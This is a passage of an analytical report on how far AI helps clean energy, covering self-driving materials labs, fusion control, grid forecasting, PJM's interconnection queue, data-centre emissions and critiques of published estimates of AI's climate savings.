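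Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, made and measured related compounds. They built a version of the A-Lab inside a sealed box of nitrogen, since traces of moisture ruin many of these materials. GPT-5 agents chose what to make. A successful sample needed the right crystal structure and a conductivity above 0.05 millisiemens per centimetre, a threshold less than a thousandth of the simulated figure. Over the course of 352 samples, the success rate rose from 1.33% for the agents' first 75 proposals to 5.33% for their last 75.

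That apparent fourfold improvement was from one good sample out of 75 to four out of 75, a difference that could easily be luck. The study also had no comparison group in which people or a simpler algorithm chose the samples. The laboratory did explore widely, making compounds with 72% of the possible pairs among 19 metals. Newer models might choose better samples.

Making the robots infinitely fast would shorten the process by only about 6%, because they need about 76 minutes to measure out, mix and later grind each sample, while each round of heating in the furnace takes 21 hours on average. With two furnaces that hold six samples each, 352 samples need nearly four weeks of heating, even if every round is full. Adding furnaces would reduce that time, and so would choosing samples better so that fewer are needed.

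The result for solar cells is more solid because the robots measured working devices. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review that still repeats the A-Lab's uncorrected count, describes a system called SPINBOT that varied ten steps in preparing perovskite cells and reached efficiencies above 23%. SPINBOT improved the recipe for a known type of cell rather than finding a new material, which may well be the quicker way to a better product when the technology already works. But a cell's efficiency when new is a poor guide to how long it will last outdoors, and durability has been the main weakness of perovskites.

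### Do scientists discover more when they have AI?

For a few months, one paper seemed to answer this question directly. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, released in late 2024 by an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described an experiment on more than 1,000 scientists at a large American company. The company had supposedly given an AI tool to randomly chosen teams at different times. Reportedly, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and product innovation rose by 17%. Well-known economists praised the paper, and newspapers covered it widely.

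In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source or reliability of the data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The paper's numbers should be discarded, even as rough estimates, but this doesn't show that AI fails to help.

The remaining evidence measures steps in the work rather than scientists' output. GNoME raised the share of candidates that pass a calculation, and the A-Lab raised the number of experiments a laboratory can do in a day. TasteVal compared AI with human experts directly, but on AI research, where an experiment can be scored in minutes. None of this shows how many more useful materials a chemist finds in a year with AI than a similar chemist without it. The experiment the MIT student described would be worth doing, and a company with several laboratories could run it.

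### Controlling fusion and finding heat underground

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. A tokamak, the most developed type of fusion machine, uses magnetic fields to hold a ring of plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from their atoms. The plasma shifts constantly, and if it touches the wall it cools and can damage the machine.

In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported in *Nature* that they had controlled a plasma in Lausanne with a neural network. The network used measurements of the magnetic fields and coil currents to adjust the voltages on 19 coils 10,000 times a second. The researchers had trained it by trial and error in a simulator and then ran it on the real machine without further training. It held the plasma in several shapes and kept two separate plasmas in the machine at once. Ordinary controllers can hold plasmas too,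 but engineers have to redesign much of the control system for each new shape, so AI's advantage here is mostly faster preparation.

In 2024, a team led from Princeton took on a harder problem, preventing tearing instabilities in the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. These instabilities can break up the magnetic fields and end a run within milliseconds. The team used data from past runs to train a model that estimates the risk of tearing up to 300 milliseconds ahead from measurements such as the plasma's temperature and density. A controller trained on that model then adjusted the heating beams and the plasma's shape to keep the pressure high without letting the risk of tearing rise too far. A weakness of this approach is that a new, larger machine has no past runs to train on.

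Companies want this kind of control for machines meant to produce more energy than they consume. DeepMind announced a collaboration with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American fusion company, in October 2025. Two months later it agreed to a partnership with the British government that also covers fusion (Fortune, 2025). Better control could save a developer months of experiments and prevent some expensive damage, but it will not make reactor walls survive years of neutron bombardment. Neither the Lausanne machine nor DIII-D generates electricity.

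Geothermal companies have trouble finding underground reservoirs of hot water because many leave no hot springs or other signs at the surface. Zanskar, an American company, used AI models of geological data to choose a site in western Nevada, and in late 2025 it announced that drilling had confirmed a reservoir hot enough for a power plant. Drilling a well is a much better test than running a simulation, but one success isn't enough to tell how often the models are wrong. A fair comparison would include every well Zanskar drilled and the success rate of geologists working without AI.

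### From a good sample to a product

Bringing a new material to market typically takes 10 to 20 years, according to the American Physical Society. The International Energy Agency's average is longer, at more than 30 years from invention to first sale, because it covers whole technologies.

Some of the delay comes from scale. The A-Lab makes a few grams of powder at a time, but a battery factory needs tonnes, and an impurity that hardly matters in the laboratory may ruin a large batch. The powder may also be in the wrong form for testing. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) recommends that robotic laboratories make samples in the shape that the measuring equipment needs, so that nobody has to press or cut them first. Cost can also rule out a material that works well. An electrolyte containing erbium depends on a rare-earth metal, and one that reacts with moisture must be kept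 dry at every step of manufacturing.

Durability tests are slow because buyers expect a solar panel to last about 25 years. Engineers can speed up ageing with heat and humidity, but they need to know that the panel fails the same way it would outdoors.

AI has already shortened one battery test. In 2020, researchers from Stanford, MIT and the Toyota Research Institute compared 224 ways of charging a lithium-ion battery in ten minutes. They used a model to predict each battery's lifetime from its first 100 charges, so they didn't have to run every battery until it died. Another algorithm chose which charging methods to try next. They found good ones in 16 days, when testing them all would have taken more than 500. The gain came from faster testing rather than better ideas. But to train the model, the researchers had first run similar batteries until they failed. A new chemistry might fail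 in new ways, so researchers would have to wait for the first batch to wear out.

According to the IEA, only 2% of the equity raised by energy start-ups went to firms with AI-related products or services, and about 1% of energy patents mention AI as part of the invention. The investment data end in 2024 and the patent data in 2022, so they don't cover the most recent AI systems. The IEA sees the low shares as a missed opportunity because many energy problems involve complex design work that suits AI. That is plausible for start-ups looking for new materials, but a company that already has a good battery and needs a billion dollars for a factory has little reason to spend the money on AI instead.

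## Can AI get more clean power from the grids we have?

A new solar farm or battery is useful only once it connects to a grid, and many grids have little spare capacity. On windy days, operators sometimes pay wind farms to shut down because the lines can't carry all their power. AI could help by running existing lines and plants closer to their real limits, which requires no new material or reactor. It could also shorten the checks new projects go through before connecting.

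### Why grids need forecasts

Grids store very little electricity, so power stations and batteries have to supply what customers are using at every moment. When demand exceeds supply, the spinning generators slow down, and the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal 50 or 60 cycles a second. If it drops too far, automatic switches cut off some customers to prevent a wider blackout.

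Some power stations take hours to start, so operators decide a day ahead which ones to run, using forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine. They also keep some plants, often gas-fired, running below full power in case the forecast is wrong. With better forecasts, they can keep fewer plants in reserve and burn less fuel.

The best-known example is a neural network that DeepMind and Google described in 2019. Trained on weather forecasts and past turbine data, it predicted the output of 700 megawatts of wind farms in the central United States 36 hours ahead and recommended how much power to promise the grid for each hour of the next day. Google reported that this had raised the value of the wind power by roughly 20%.

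The 20% gain was in the value of the electricity, not the amount. For example, a wind farm that generates 1,000 megawatt-hours might earn $30,000 by selling the power as it comes, but $36,000 by promising it for particular hours. Google compared its system with making no promises at all. An ordinary forecast would have allowed some promises too, so the figure doesn't show how much the neural network added. Google measured the result itself, on working wind farms, early in the system's use.

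Britain's grid operator reported in 2019 that machine learning developed with the Alan Turing Institute had improved the accuracy of its solar forecasts by 33%. The amount of gas saved would depend on how much reserve the operators then felt safe giving up. Grid operators already use forecasting programs, so they can switch to AI without much disruption. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that Santee Cooper, a utility in South Carolina, is moving to AI-driven forecasting with Google.

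### Batteries, power lines and faults

A battery owner must decide when to charge and when to sell, and a bad guess can leave the battery empty at the evening peak. Models that predict prices and weather help, and many owners already leave the decision to software. But the revenue they report depends on local prices as well as the algorithm. A fair test would run two identical batteries at the same site, with AI scheduling one and an older program scheduling the other.

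Customers can also move their demand to times when power is plentiful. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, Arizona, the company Emerald AI and its partners cut the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours while the grid was under strain. Software slowed or paused computing jobs that could wait and kept the urgent ones running. The partners measured the result themselves, on a cluster far smaller than a modern AI data centre.

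Power lines can often carry more power than operators allow. Current heats a line, which makes it expand and sag towards the ground, so many operators set a fixed limit that would be safe on a hot, still day. Wind cools the line, so it can safely carry more on a windy day, which is also when wind farms need the extra capacity. Under dynamic line rating, operators adjust the limit to the weather.

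In a demonstration for the US Department of Energy, the Texas utility Oncor found that dynamic ratings gave its lines about 6–14% more capacity on average than ratings adjusted only for air temperature. PPL, a Pennsylvania utility, has used dynamic ratings routinely since 2022. Oncor's gain came from sensors and ordinary physics, not AI. AI can help by forecasting the next day's limit, which operators need when they schedule power stations, and by estimating the wind along stretches of line without sensors.

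AI can also identify equipment that is likely to fail. Researchers ranked the manholes over Con Edison's underground cables in New York by their risk of a fire or explosion. The top 2% of the list included 11% of the manholes that had recently had one, about five times as many as a random selection would be expected to include. The study tested the predictions and didn't measure how many failures inspections prevented. Fault detection mostly makes supply more reliable, and it adds clean power only when the failing part would have kept a wind or solar farm from supplying the grid.

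The IEA estimates that AI could unlock up to 175 gigawatts (GW) of transmission capacity in existing lines. Like the power-plant savings of up to $110 billion a year, this is a potential gain that assumes many barriers to adoption fall. The value of the extra capacity would depend on its location, since adding capacity to an uncongested line doesn't deliver more clean power.

### Speeding up the connection queue

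Before a power plant connects, the grid operator has to check that it won't overload lines or destabilise the system, and work out which upgrades its developer must pay for. When one project drops out, the costs for the others can change and engineers may have to repeat the study, so speculative projects slow down serious ones.

PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern US states and Washington, DC, has had one of the worst backlogs. In April 2025, PJM (2025) announced a multi-year project to process applications faster, with Google and Tapestry, a grid software project at Google's parent company, Alphabet.

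Their first tool, HyperQ, is an AI agent that reads applications and flags errors. An application can run to 6,000 pages and must include technical drawings, proof that the developer controls the land, and often signatures in ink. Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog* reports that HyperQ does in minutes what normally takes weeks. Google paid for that article, and the comparison covers only the time spent reading.

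Developers had submitted 811 projects by 27 April 2026, when PJM closed its first application window under new rules. PJM (2026) said that HyperQ was already helping with the reviews and that it expected the tool to reduce study times. PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026) reports that 715 projects, totalling 201.5 GW, moved on to the studies in August. PJM gave no figure for the time HyperQ had saved and said it would evaluate the tool's impact throughout the cycle. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* is more upbeat, describing both PJM and the utility Duke Energy as finding success with AI in parts of the process.

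Even if HyperQ works perfectly, it can save only a limited amount of time. *Cycle 01 Application Reminders* (Nestel, 2026) lists three phases of study after the application review, each followed by a point at which developers decide whether to continue. The later steps can take years. *PJM approves fast-track interconnection for 2.1 GW from Engie, LS Power* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM approved two battery projects on a fast track in October 2026 and expects them to be running by mid-2029.

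| Stage | Time | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Application review | At most 14 weeks (27 April to 3 August 2026) | Checking documents, where HyperQ helps |
| Studies and agreement | One to two years by design, ending in 2028 | Modelling the grid, waiting for developers' decisions, assigning costs |
| Permits, equipment and construction | Under three years for the fast-tracked batteries | Local approval, finance, delivery and building |

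If HyperQ had made the review instant, projects would have gained about 14 weeks at most.

Software that does the engineering calculations could save more time. pv magazine's *Grid operator PJM enters collaboration to streamline interconnection applications* (2025) quotes David Rosner, a federal energy commissioner, on SUGAR, a tool from Pearl Street Technologies. MISO, another large US grid operator, used SUGAR to reproduce a study that had taken nearly two years. The new run took 10 days and produced "largely similar results". This is the most impressive speed-up in grid planning so far, though SUGAR relies more on automation and fast physics calculations than on machine learning. MISO was also rerunning a finished study, so it didn't have to wait for developers to correct applications or decide whether to withdraw.

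MISO's queue is still slow. In November 2026 the operator needed new rules to avoid delaying about 125 GW of projects (Howland 2026, *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*). Most US grid regions are in the middle of reforms, according to Grid Strategies' *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report*. But in June the trade group Advanced Energy United said there was no evidence yet that they were processing requests faster (Howland 2026, *Grid operators making ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform*). Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, is working with MIT on machine learning for connection planning (Walton 2026, *Machine Learning Curves*).

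PJM's own plan to speed up grid connections relies mostly on changing the process. On 16 November 2026 it proposed cutting study time from two years to one, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026). It would study power plants and large customers together, and require money and proof of readiness earlier to deter speculative developers. AI might make the one-year target easier to meet, but if PJM meets it, it will be hard to tell how much was due to AI and how much to the new rules.

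A faster queue also doesn't favour clean power. Gas plants make up 99.8 GW of the 201.5 GW that PJM accepted for study. Batteries account for 60 GW and nuclear for 17.3 GW, while wind and solar farms without batteries come to less than 16 GW.

### After the studies

Since 2020, PJM has signed connection agreements with projects totalling 103 GW. Jason Connell, PJM's head of planning, is quoted in POWER Magazine as saying that only 23 GW of this has gone into service and that developers have withdrawn another 26 GW. The remaining 54 GW needs nothing more from PJM, but many of the projects are late, and developers name permits as their greatest obstacle. Connell has an interest in showing that PJM isn't to blame, and some developers may have lost their financing or their place in a factory's order book while waiting years for an agreement. Still, faster connection studies now would not directly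 help those 54 GW.

If a battery project spends two years in studies and three years on permits, equipment and construction, halving the study time would cut the total from five years to four. Even if the studies took no time, the project would still take three years, a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

Gas plants take longer to complete, now between five and seven years, because of turbine backlogs and competition for construction firms, according to Canary Media's *PJM has finally greenlit a lot of new clean power*. One developer of a $2 billion gas plant had a place in a fast-track review but asked to change its project because of the turbine backlog, Howland (2026) reported in *PJM opposes waiver for $2B gas-fired plant in fast-track interconnection review*. PJM objected that the change would be unfair to other developers.

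### Why energy companies adopt AI slowly

Energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier to using more AI in a survey the IEA published in April 2026. A utility needs people who understand both the grid and the AI model, because a control-room engineer has to know when to overrule a forecast. Better AI may ease part of this shortage by writing the software, but someone at the utility would still have to judge whether the software was safe to use.

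Fragmented data are another barrier. Planners often keep several models of the same grid, and pv magazine reports that a change to one has to be copied into all the others. To avoid this, Tapestry is building a unified model for PJM, which will have to combine information ranging from the weather to the condition of transformers. Outside developers may get no data at all, because open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. A start-up with a promising forecasting method may therefore be unable to test it on a real grid. Some equipment also lacks the digital connections needed to send data or receive instructions.

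Companies also worry about privacy and cybersecurity. A hacker who broke into a forecasting program might cause an expensive mistake, but one who took over software that controls equipment could cut off customers' power. The IEA notes that AI also makes cyberattacks easier and more powerful. New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and warned of a "growing dependency", according to Utility Dive.

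A survey of companies may not reveal their incentives. Regulators in much of the United States let utilities earn a return on the money they invest in equipment. So even a utility with skilled staff can make more profit by building a new line than by buying cheap software that makes the line unnecessary.

### Data centres in the same queue

AI's growth makes some of these shortages worse. Data centres need grid connections, transformers and power lines, as do solar farms and batteries. If factories are already making as many large transformers as they can, each one that goes to a data centre leaves another buyer waiting. PJM expects demand on its grid to rise by up to 70 GW by 2038, mostly because of data centres and other large customers.

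Some developers are avoiding the wait for a grid connection by building gas plants next to their data centres. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA, though data centres account for only part of that. A data centre that relies on its own gas plant needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in use. The IEA puts the planned on-site gas projects for US data centres at 47 GW (Kauf, 2026, *Powering the Digital Economy*), but only about a fifth of the projects have begun clearing land or building.

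The turbine shortage has mixed effects on clean power. A utility that can't get a gas turbine may keep an old coal plant open, or it may choose batteries instead. One expert told Canary Media that batteries can be ready about two years sooner than gas. Technology companies buy more renewable power under long-term contracts than any other group of companies, so they help pay for clean projects while competing with them for equipment.

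### Letting data centres use less at the right time

Grids are built for the few hours a year when demand is highest, and most have spare capacity the rest of the time. A data centre that agrees to cut its demand in those hours could connect without waiting for new lines and power plants. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that US grids could take on 76 GW of new demand if the new users cut their annual electricity use by an average of 0.25%. The estimate leaves out bottlenecks on particular lines, which could rule out many sites.

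Grid operators are starting to offer such deals. PJM's November proposal includes a service for customers who can limit their use of the grid, and an interim version for those waiting for upgrades. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that other operators' plans also cover flexible demand. Batteries would let a data centre draw less from the grid without pausing its computers. The IEA expects data centres to have 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030, mainly to smooth the rapid power swings that AI causes, and thinks they could also support the grid if the incentives are right.

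Google has made the power use of some of its data centres flexible, but its head of data-centre energy told Lutz (2026), in *Google to fund 100-MW virtual power plant in PJM*, that paying other customers to shift their use is often faster and cheaper. In a virtual power plant, a company coordinates such customers' batteries, thermostats or machines. Google expanded its PJM project from 100 MW in June 2026 to more than 1 GW by October, according to Howland (2026), in *Google supersizes PJM virtual power plant to more than 1 GW*. Customers in PJM earned $523.6 million from cutting or shifting their demand in 2025, more than three times as much as the year before. But 88% of that came from emergency programmes, so customers still earn very little for moving demand on ordinary days to match the wind and sun.

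## Will AI cut more greenhouse gases than it causes?

AI causes emissions mainly through the electricity that data centres use. It can also cut emissions, for example by helping a haulage firm burn less diesel. Published estimates of the possible reductions are several times larger than the emissions of data centres, but they assume people will use AI tools far more widely than now. Nobody has measured the total reduction so far, so it is unknown whether AI cuts more emissions than it causes.

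### What data centres emit

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and the IEA expects them to use 950 in 2030. It expects their emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes of CO2 in 2035, a little under 1% of today's energy-related emissions. Its projection a year earlier was 300 million tonnes, according to AFP's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). IEA slides (2025) give an upper figure of 500 million.

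These figures cover everything data centres do, including streaming video and storing files. *The AI Climate Hoax*, by the energy analyst Joshi (2026), cites an estimate that AI alone caused 33 to 80 million tonnes of emissions in 2025. AI's share is growing, since AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity that year than the year before. The IEA counts only the emissions from generating the electricity, which leaves out those from running backup generators and making chips, steel and concrete.

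Emissions also depend on which power stations meet the extra demand. Joshi notes that Duke Energy, a utility in the Carolinas, will run several coal plants into the late 2030s, partly because of data centres. Coal power emits about twice as much CO2 per kilowatt-hour as the world average for electricity, so a calculation based on that average would understate the emissions there.

### Cheaper queries and bigger tasks

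The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a Microsoft study, estimates that a typical query to a leading model takes 0.31 watt-hours, enough to run a 10-watt light bulb for about two minutes. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* gives a similar figure, down from 2.9 watt-hours in 2024. Part of that drop probably reflects better measurement, because the Microsoft study found that some prominent public estimates were 4 to 20 times too high.

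The IEA calculates that if people replaced all their ordinary web searches with simple AI queries, those queries would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres use now.

But people are giving AI much bigger tasks. An agent that writes software calls its model repeatedly, and each call can produce far more text than a chatbot's reply. Ritchie estimates in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that such tasks use several to tens of watt-hours each. An office worker who asked a chatbot 20 questions a day at 0.3 watt-hours each would use 6 watt-hours a day. If she switched to giving an agent five tasks a day at 30 watt-hours each, she would use 150 watt-hours, or 25 times as much. Even if the agent then became ten times as efficient, she would still use two and a half times as much as she did with the chatbot.

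Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, attributes the projected growth in AI's energy use to new uses like these. Shortages will slow this growth for a while. The IEA expects memory chips to stay scarce until at least the end of 2027, and thinks bottlenecks have made its highest projections for 2030 less likely.

### What existing tools could save

The IEA's *AI and climate change* estimates that existing AI tools could avoid 1,400 million tonnes of CO2 in 2035 if industry, transport and buildings adopted them widely. The estimate comes from the IEA's Widespread Adoption Case and doesn't count any discoveries AI might make. Most of the individual savings are modest, but they add up to a large total across whole sectors. A better fuel mix can make cement production more than 2% more efficient, better routes and driving can save 5–10% of a vehicle's fuel, and better control of heating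 and cooling can save around 10% of a building's energy.

If data centres emit 350 million tonnes in 2035, AI tools would need to deliver only a quarter of the possible savings to offset them, or 36% if emissions reach 500 million tonnes. The IEA warns that there is currently "no momentum" that could ensure wide adoption of these tools, and that their total effect could be marginal even in 2035. Heating software, for instance, can't do much in a building without digital controls, and installing them takes money and an electrician.

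### How Stern and colleagues reach a larger figure

In 2025, Stern, Romani and colleagues estimated in *Green and intelligent* that AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions by the equivalent of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of CO2 a year by 2035. The estimate covers only electricity, meat and dairy, and cars, which together cause nearly half of the world's emissions.

The answer depends partly on how quickly people adopt cleaner products. New technologies often follow an S-curve, spreading slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once most buyers have switched. Stern and colleagues based each sector's curve on the history of similar technologies. To place a product on its curve, they rated its affordability, its attractiveness and how easily people can get it, each on a five-point scale from −2 to 2.

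They then chose weights for the three ratings that fitted the market in 2023, relying on experts to say which rating mattered most in each sector. The weighted ratings give a "maturity score". Each of the 125 possible combinations of grades corresponds to a market share.

For example, suppose attractiveness counts for 50% of the score, affordability for 30% and access for 20%. A plant-based sausage that rates 0 for attractiveness, −1 for affordability and 1 for access would score −0.1. If AI improved its taste enough to raise attractiveness by one grade, its score would rise to 0.4, and its market share, read from the curve, might rise from 10% to 25%. These numbers are invented, but Stern and colleagues followed the same steps.

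The curves are based on real technologies, but AI's effect is based on a judgement that a grade will improve. Nobody measured how much better AI makes a sausage taste, or how many more people would then buy it. Because there are only five grades, one such judgement can change the projected market share a lot. Stern and colleagues criticise earlier estimates by Google and Microsoft for not disclosing all their methods, but Stern and colleagues' own data aren't openly available, so outsiders can't easily test other grades.

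| Sector | What AI would change | Low total | High total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Up to 20% more output from wind and solar | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | More people choose alternative proteins | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Cars | More shared journeys, cheaper electric cars, better-placed chargers | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total, billion tonnes a year | | 3.2 | 5.4 |

### Would people switch from meat and milk?

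Alternative proteins are meat and dairy substitutes made from plants, microbes or animal cells grown in tanks. They account for 56% of the high total. Stern and colleagues expect these products to have 8–14% of the market in 2035 without AI. Reaching the high total would require a 27–50% share, and even the low total would require at least 18%.

The market is far from that. Boston Consulting Group estimated that alternatives had about 2% of the world market for animal protein in 2020, and its most optimistic forecast for 2035 was 22%. In the United States, plant-based meat was only about 1% of retail meat sales in 2024, and its sales had fallen for two years. If the world share is still about 2% in 2026, it would have to grow by a third a year to reach 27% in 2035, and by 43% a year to reach 50%. Even the projection without AI would require growth of 17–24% a year.

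Plant-based milk is more encouraging. It makes up about 14% of US retail milk sales, which suggests that people will switch when a substitute suits their habits. AI may well help find proteins with a better taste or texture, but the high total also assumes that AI makes alternatives as cheap as every kind of meat and dairy product. That would take factories and cheap ingredients as well as good recipes. Italy and several US states have also banned the sale of meat grown from cells.

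Stern and colleagues' less extreme food scenario saves 0.9 to 1.6 billion tonnes. Using the upper figure would reduce the high total from 5.4 to 4.0 billion tonnes.

### Would wind and solar farms produce 20% more?

The largest item in the low total, the 1.8 billion tonnes from electricity, depends on AI raising the load factor of wind and solar farms by up to 20%. The load factor is a plant's actual output as a share of what it would produce if it ran constantly at full power. Stern and colleagues cite work on wind power by the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) for the 20% figure, but NREL's results for one well-studied technique are much smaller.

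That technique is wake steering, in which operators turn the front turbines slightly so that the slow air behind them misses the next row. Field trials led by NREL suggested it could raise a wind farm's annual output by 1–2%, according to the Department of Energy's *Wake Steering Performance Evaluated at Scale* (2019). *Artificial intelligence aided wind plant optimization* (2024) modelled wake steering across the United States and found negligible gains in some settings. That study's figure close to 20% was for land use, which NREL reported could fall by 18% on average at future wind farms.

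Wake steering doesn't apply to solar panels. AI could increase the output of both wind and solar by reducing how often grid operators switch them off, but this could add 20% only if operators now waste at least a sixth of all wind and solar power, and few grids waste that much over a year. Google's well-known 20% gain was in the value of wind power, not the amount.

The electricity calculation looks reasonable except for the 20% gain. According to *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings*, using 1% more renewable power would avoid 120 million tonnes of CO2 by 2035. At that rate, a 20% gain would avoid 2.4 billion tonnes, more than Stern and colleagues claim, but a gain of 1–2% would avoid only about 0.1 to 0.2 billion tonnes.

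With that correction, the low total falls from 3.2 billion tonnes to about 1.5. Stern and colleagues estimate the extra emissions from data centres at 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes, so at the upper end AI would cut only about as much as it adds. The corrected total is still three or four times the IEA's projections for data centres, but more than half of it comes from people giving up meat and dairy.

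The IEA's estimate of 1.4 billion tonnes and the corrected total measure different things, so the first doesn't confirm the second. The IEA scaled up the effects of existing tools in industry, transport and buildings, and counted only CO2. Stern and colleagues left out most of industry and all buildings, included methane from cattle, and assumed AI would help invent better foods and batteries. The two overlap mainly in road transport, where Stern and colleagues find their smallest saving.

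### How strong is the evidence behind the claims?

Joshi's report collected 154 claims that AI reduces emissions and checked what each one cited. Of these, 26% cited published academic papers, 29% cited company publications and 36% cited nothing. Only four concerned consumer generative AI such as ChatGPT, and all four came from a Microsoft document published in 2023. One of them was that an AI assistant helps programmers write code up to 55% faster, which is not in itself a cut in emissions.

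Non-profits including Beyond Fossil Fuels and Climate Action Against Disinformation commissioned the research, according to the Guardian article *Claims that AI can help fix climate dismissed as greenwashing*, reposted on e-mc2.gr. Google defended its estimates, Microsoft declined to comment and the IEA did not respond.

Some of the claimed savings have weak support. The IEA cited a website with no named authors for its claim that AI helped the cruise company Carnival cut fuel use by 5%. Google said that its tool for mapping sunny roofs would help partners avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions from installations in 2024, about 6,000 times what running the tool emitted. But that figure counts all the emissions the solar panels avoid, and many homeowners would have bought panels anyway. If the tool was responsible for 1% of the benefit, it would have avoided 60,000 tonnes, still 60 times its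 own emissions. So the tool may well be worthwhile even though the published figure is far too high.

The claims the review examined came from only eight sources, four of them from Microsoft, so its percentages don't describe the whole industry. Joshi didn't test the models behind the large global estimates. Stern and colleagues found that AI could bring the three sectors 36% closer to an ambitious path, which Joshi misreports as a predicted 36% cut in global emissions. Stand.earth's *Report exposes Big Tech’s AI climate hoax* (2026) goes further than the evidence by calling 74% of the claims "unproven". Published papers can be wrong, and a company can measure a real saving without publishing one.

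Joshi's more important argument is that the AI systems that cut emissions are mostly different from the ones that cause them. Joshi cites projections that generative AI will use 6 to 14 times as much electricity in 2030 as other AI. If that is right, a company can't justify a new data centre by pointing to wind forecasts that would run without it.

This argument is weaker now than in 2025, when Joshi collected the claims. People have since begun using generative models to choose materials for solar cells and to check applications to connect power plants to the grid, so some climate work now depends on them. Joshi also counted narrow generative systems, such as a chatbot trained only on climate reports, as "traditional" AI, which makes the division between traditional and generative AI look clearer than it is. But nobody has yet shown that general-purpose chatbots or agents have cut emissions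 substantially.

### When savings lead to more consumption

When AI makes something cheaper to use, people may use more of it, which is called the rebound effect. Suppose a haulage firm burns a million litres of diesel a year, and AI route-planning cuts its fuel use per kilometre by 10%. If its lorries drive the same distance, the firm saves 100,000 litres. If lower prices bring in more orders and the lorries drive 4% further, the firm burns 936,000 litres and saves only 64,000, so the rebound cancels 36% of the saving. If the lorries drive a little over 11% further, the firm saves no fuel.

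The effect on the whole economy could be smaller, because some of the new orders would be taken from rivals, who would then burn less fuel. It could also be larger if the change attracts people who used to take cleaner transport. The IEA gives the example of self-driving cars drawing passengers away from public transport.

If 100 commuters each drive 10,000 kilometres a year in cars that emit 150 grams of CO2 per kilometre, self-driving software that cuts fuel use by 10% would save 15 tonnes of CO2 a year. But each bus passenger who switched to one of these cars would add 1.35 tonnes if the buses kept running, so 12 of them would more than cancel the saving. With electric cars, both the saving and the added emissions would be smaller. Stern and colleagues attribute 0.4 billion tonnes of savings to shared journeys, but don't include any rebound effects.

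AI could also raise energy use by speeding up economic growth. The IEA estimates that this growth could raise energy demand by 1–4%. It also estimates that AI could save 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, about 3% of the energy the world's consumers use. Growth could therefore cancel anywhere from about a third of the saving to more than all of it, before counting the energy data centres use.

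Energy use could grow without raising emissions if solar panels supplied the extra energy. The IEA finds that energy policies and technologies will affect demand much more than AI-driven growth will. Evans reports that many governments are already changing policy, promoting electrification to protect themselves from oil and gas shocks after the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz.

### AI that helps to extract oil and gas

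Oil and gas companies use AI to interpret underground surveys and decide where to drill. In 2019 Microsoft said its technology, including machine learning, could help ExxonMobil raise production in the Permian Basin, a large American oilfield, by up to 50,000 barrels a day by 2025. Burning that much extra oil and gas would emit about 7 million tonnes of CO2 a year, slightly more than the 6 million tonnes Google linked to its solar tool.

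The 7 million tonnes is an upper limit too. ExxonMobil might have raised production without the technology, and extra oil from one company lowers the price, which leads others to pump less. If other producers cut their output by half of ExxonMobil's increase, the net increase would be about 3.5 million tonnes. Microsoft's figure was also a forecast. Nobody has published a reliable total for the oil and gas that AI has added worldwide.

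Stern and colleagues say that they did not consider AI's effects on activities that cause high emissions. This is a serious gap, because an estimate that includes AI's help for solar farms but not for oilfields will make AI look better for the climate than it is.

### The best-measured savings

Some savings have been measured rather than projected. In 2022 researchers from DeepMind and the building-equipment company Trane reported that, in live tests at two sites, AI had cut the energy used for cooling by 9% and 13% compared with the ordinary control systems. These results are close to the 10% the IEA uses for buildings. Two sites are too few to represent the world's buildings, but the comparison with ordinary control systems makes this better evidence than a company's case study.

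Finding methane leaks could cut emissions much more. Methane, the main component of natural gas, warms the climate about 30 times as much as the same mass of CO2 over a century. AI models can search satellite images for methane plumes much faster than analysts can. A leak of 5 tonnes an hour, if it continued for a year, would cause as much warming as 1.3 million tonnes of CO2. Stopping it might mean replacing a valve or relighting a flare.

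The results are also unusually easy to check, because the satellite can pass over again after the repair. The main uncertainty is how long the leak would have lasted without the alert. UNEP uses AI and satellites to alert governments and companies to large leaks, and it has confirmed repairs in several countries, including Algeria. But in 2025 it reported that recipients had responded to only 12% of its alerts, up from 1% a year earlier. Getting owners to repair the leaks UNEP has already found would cut emissions sooner than a better detection model.

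## Can AI raise food production, and which farmers would gain?

AI could help farmers produce more food by forecasting the weather, speeding up crop breeding, targeting chemicals and giving advice. Breeding has the best evidence of higher yields, though most of that evidence comes from statistical methods older than today's AI. Forecasts change what farmers plant, and camera-guided sprayers reduce what large farms spend on weedkiller. Small farmers often like chatbots, but hardly any studies have measured whether using them improves harvests.

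### Forecasting the start of the monsoon

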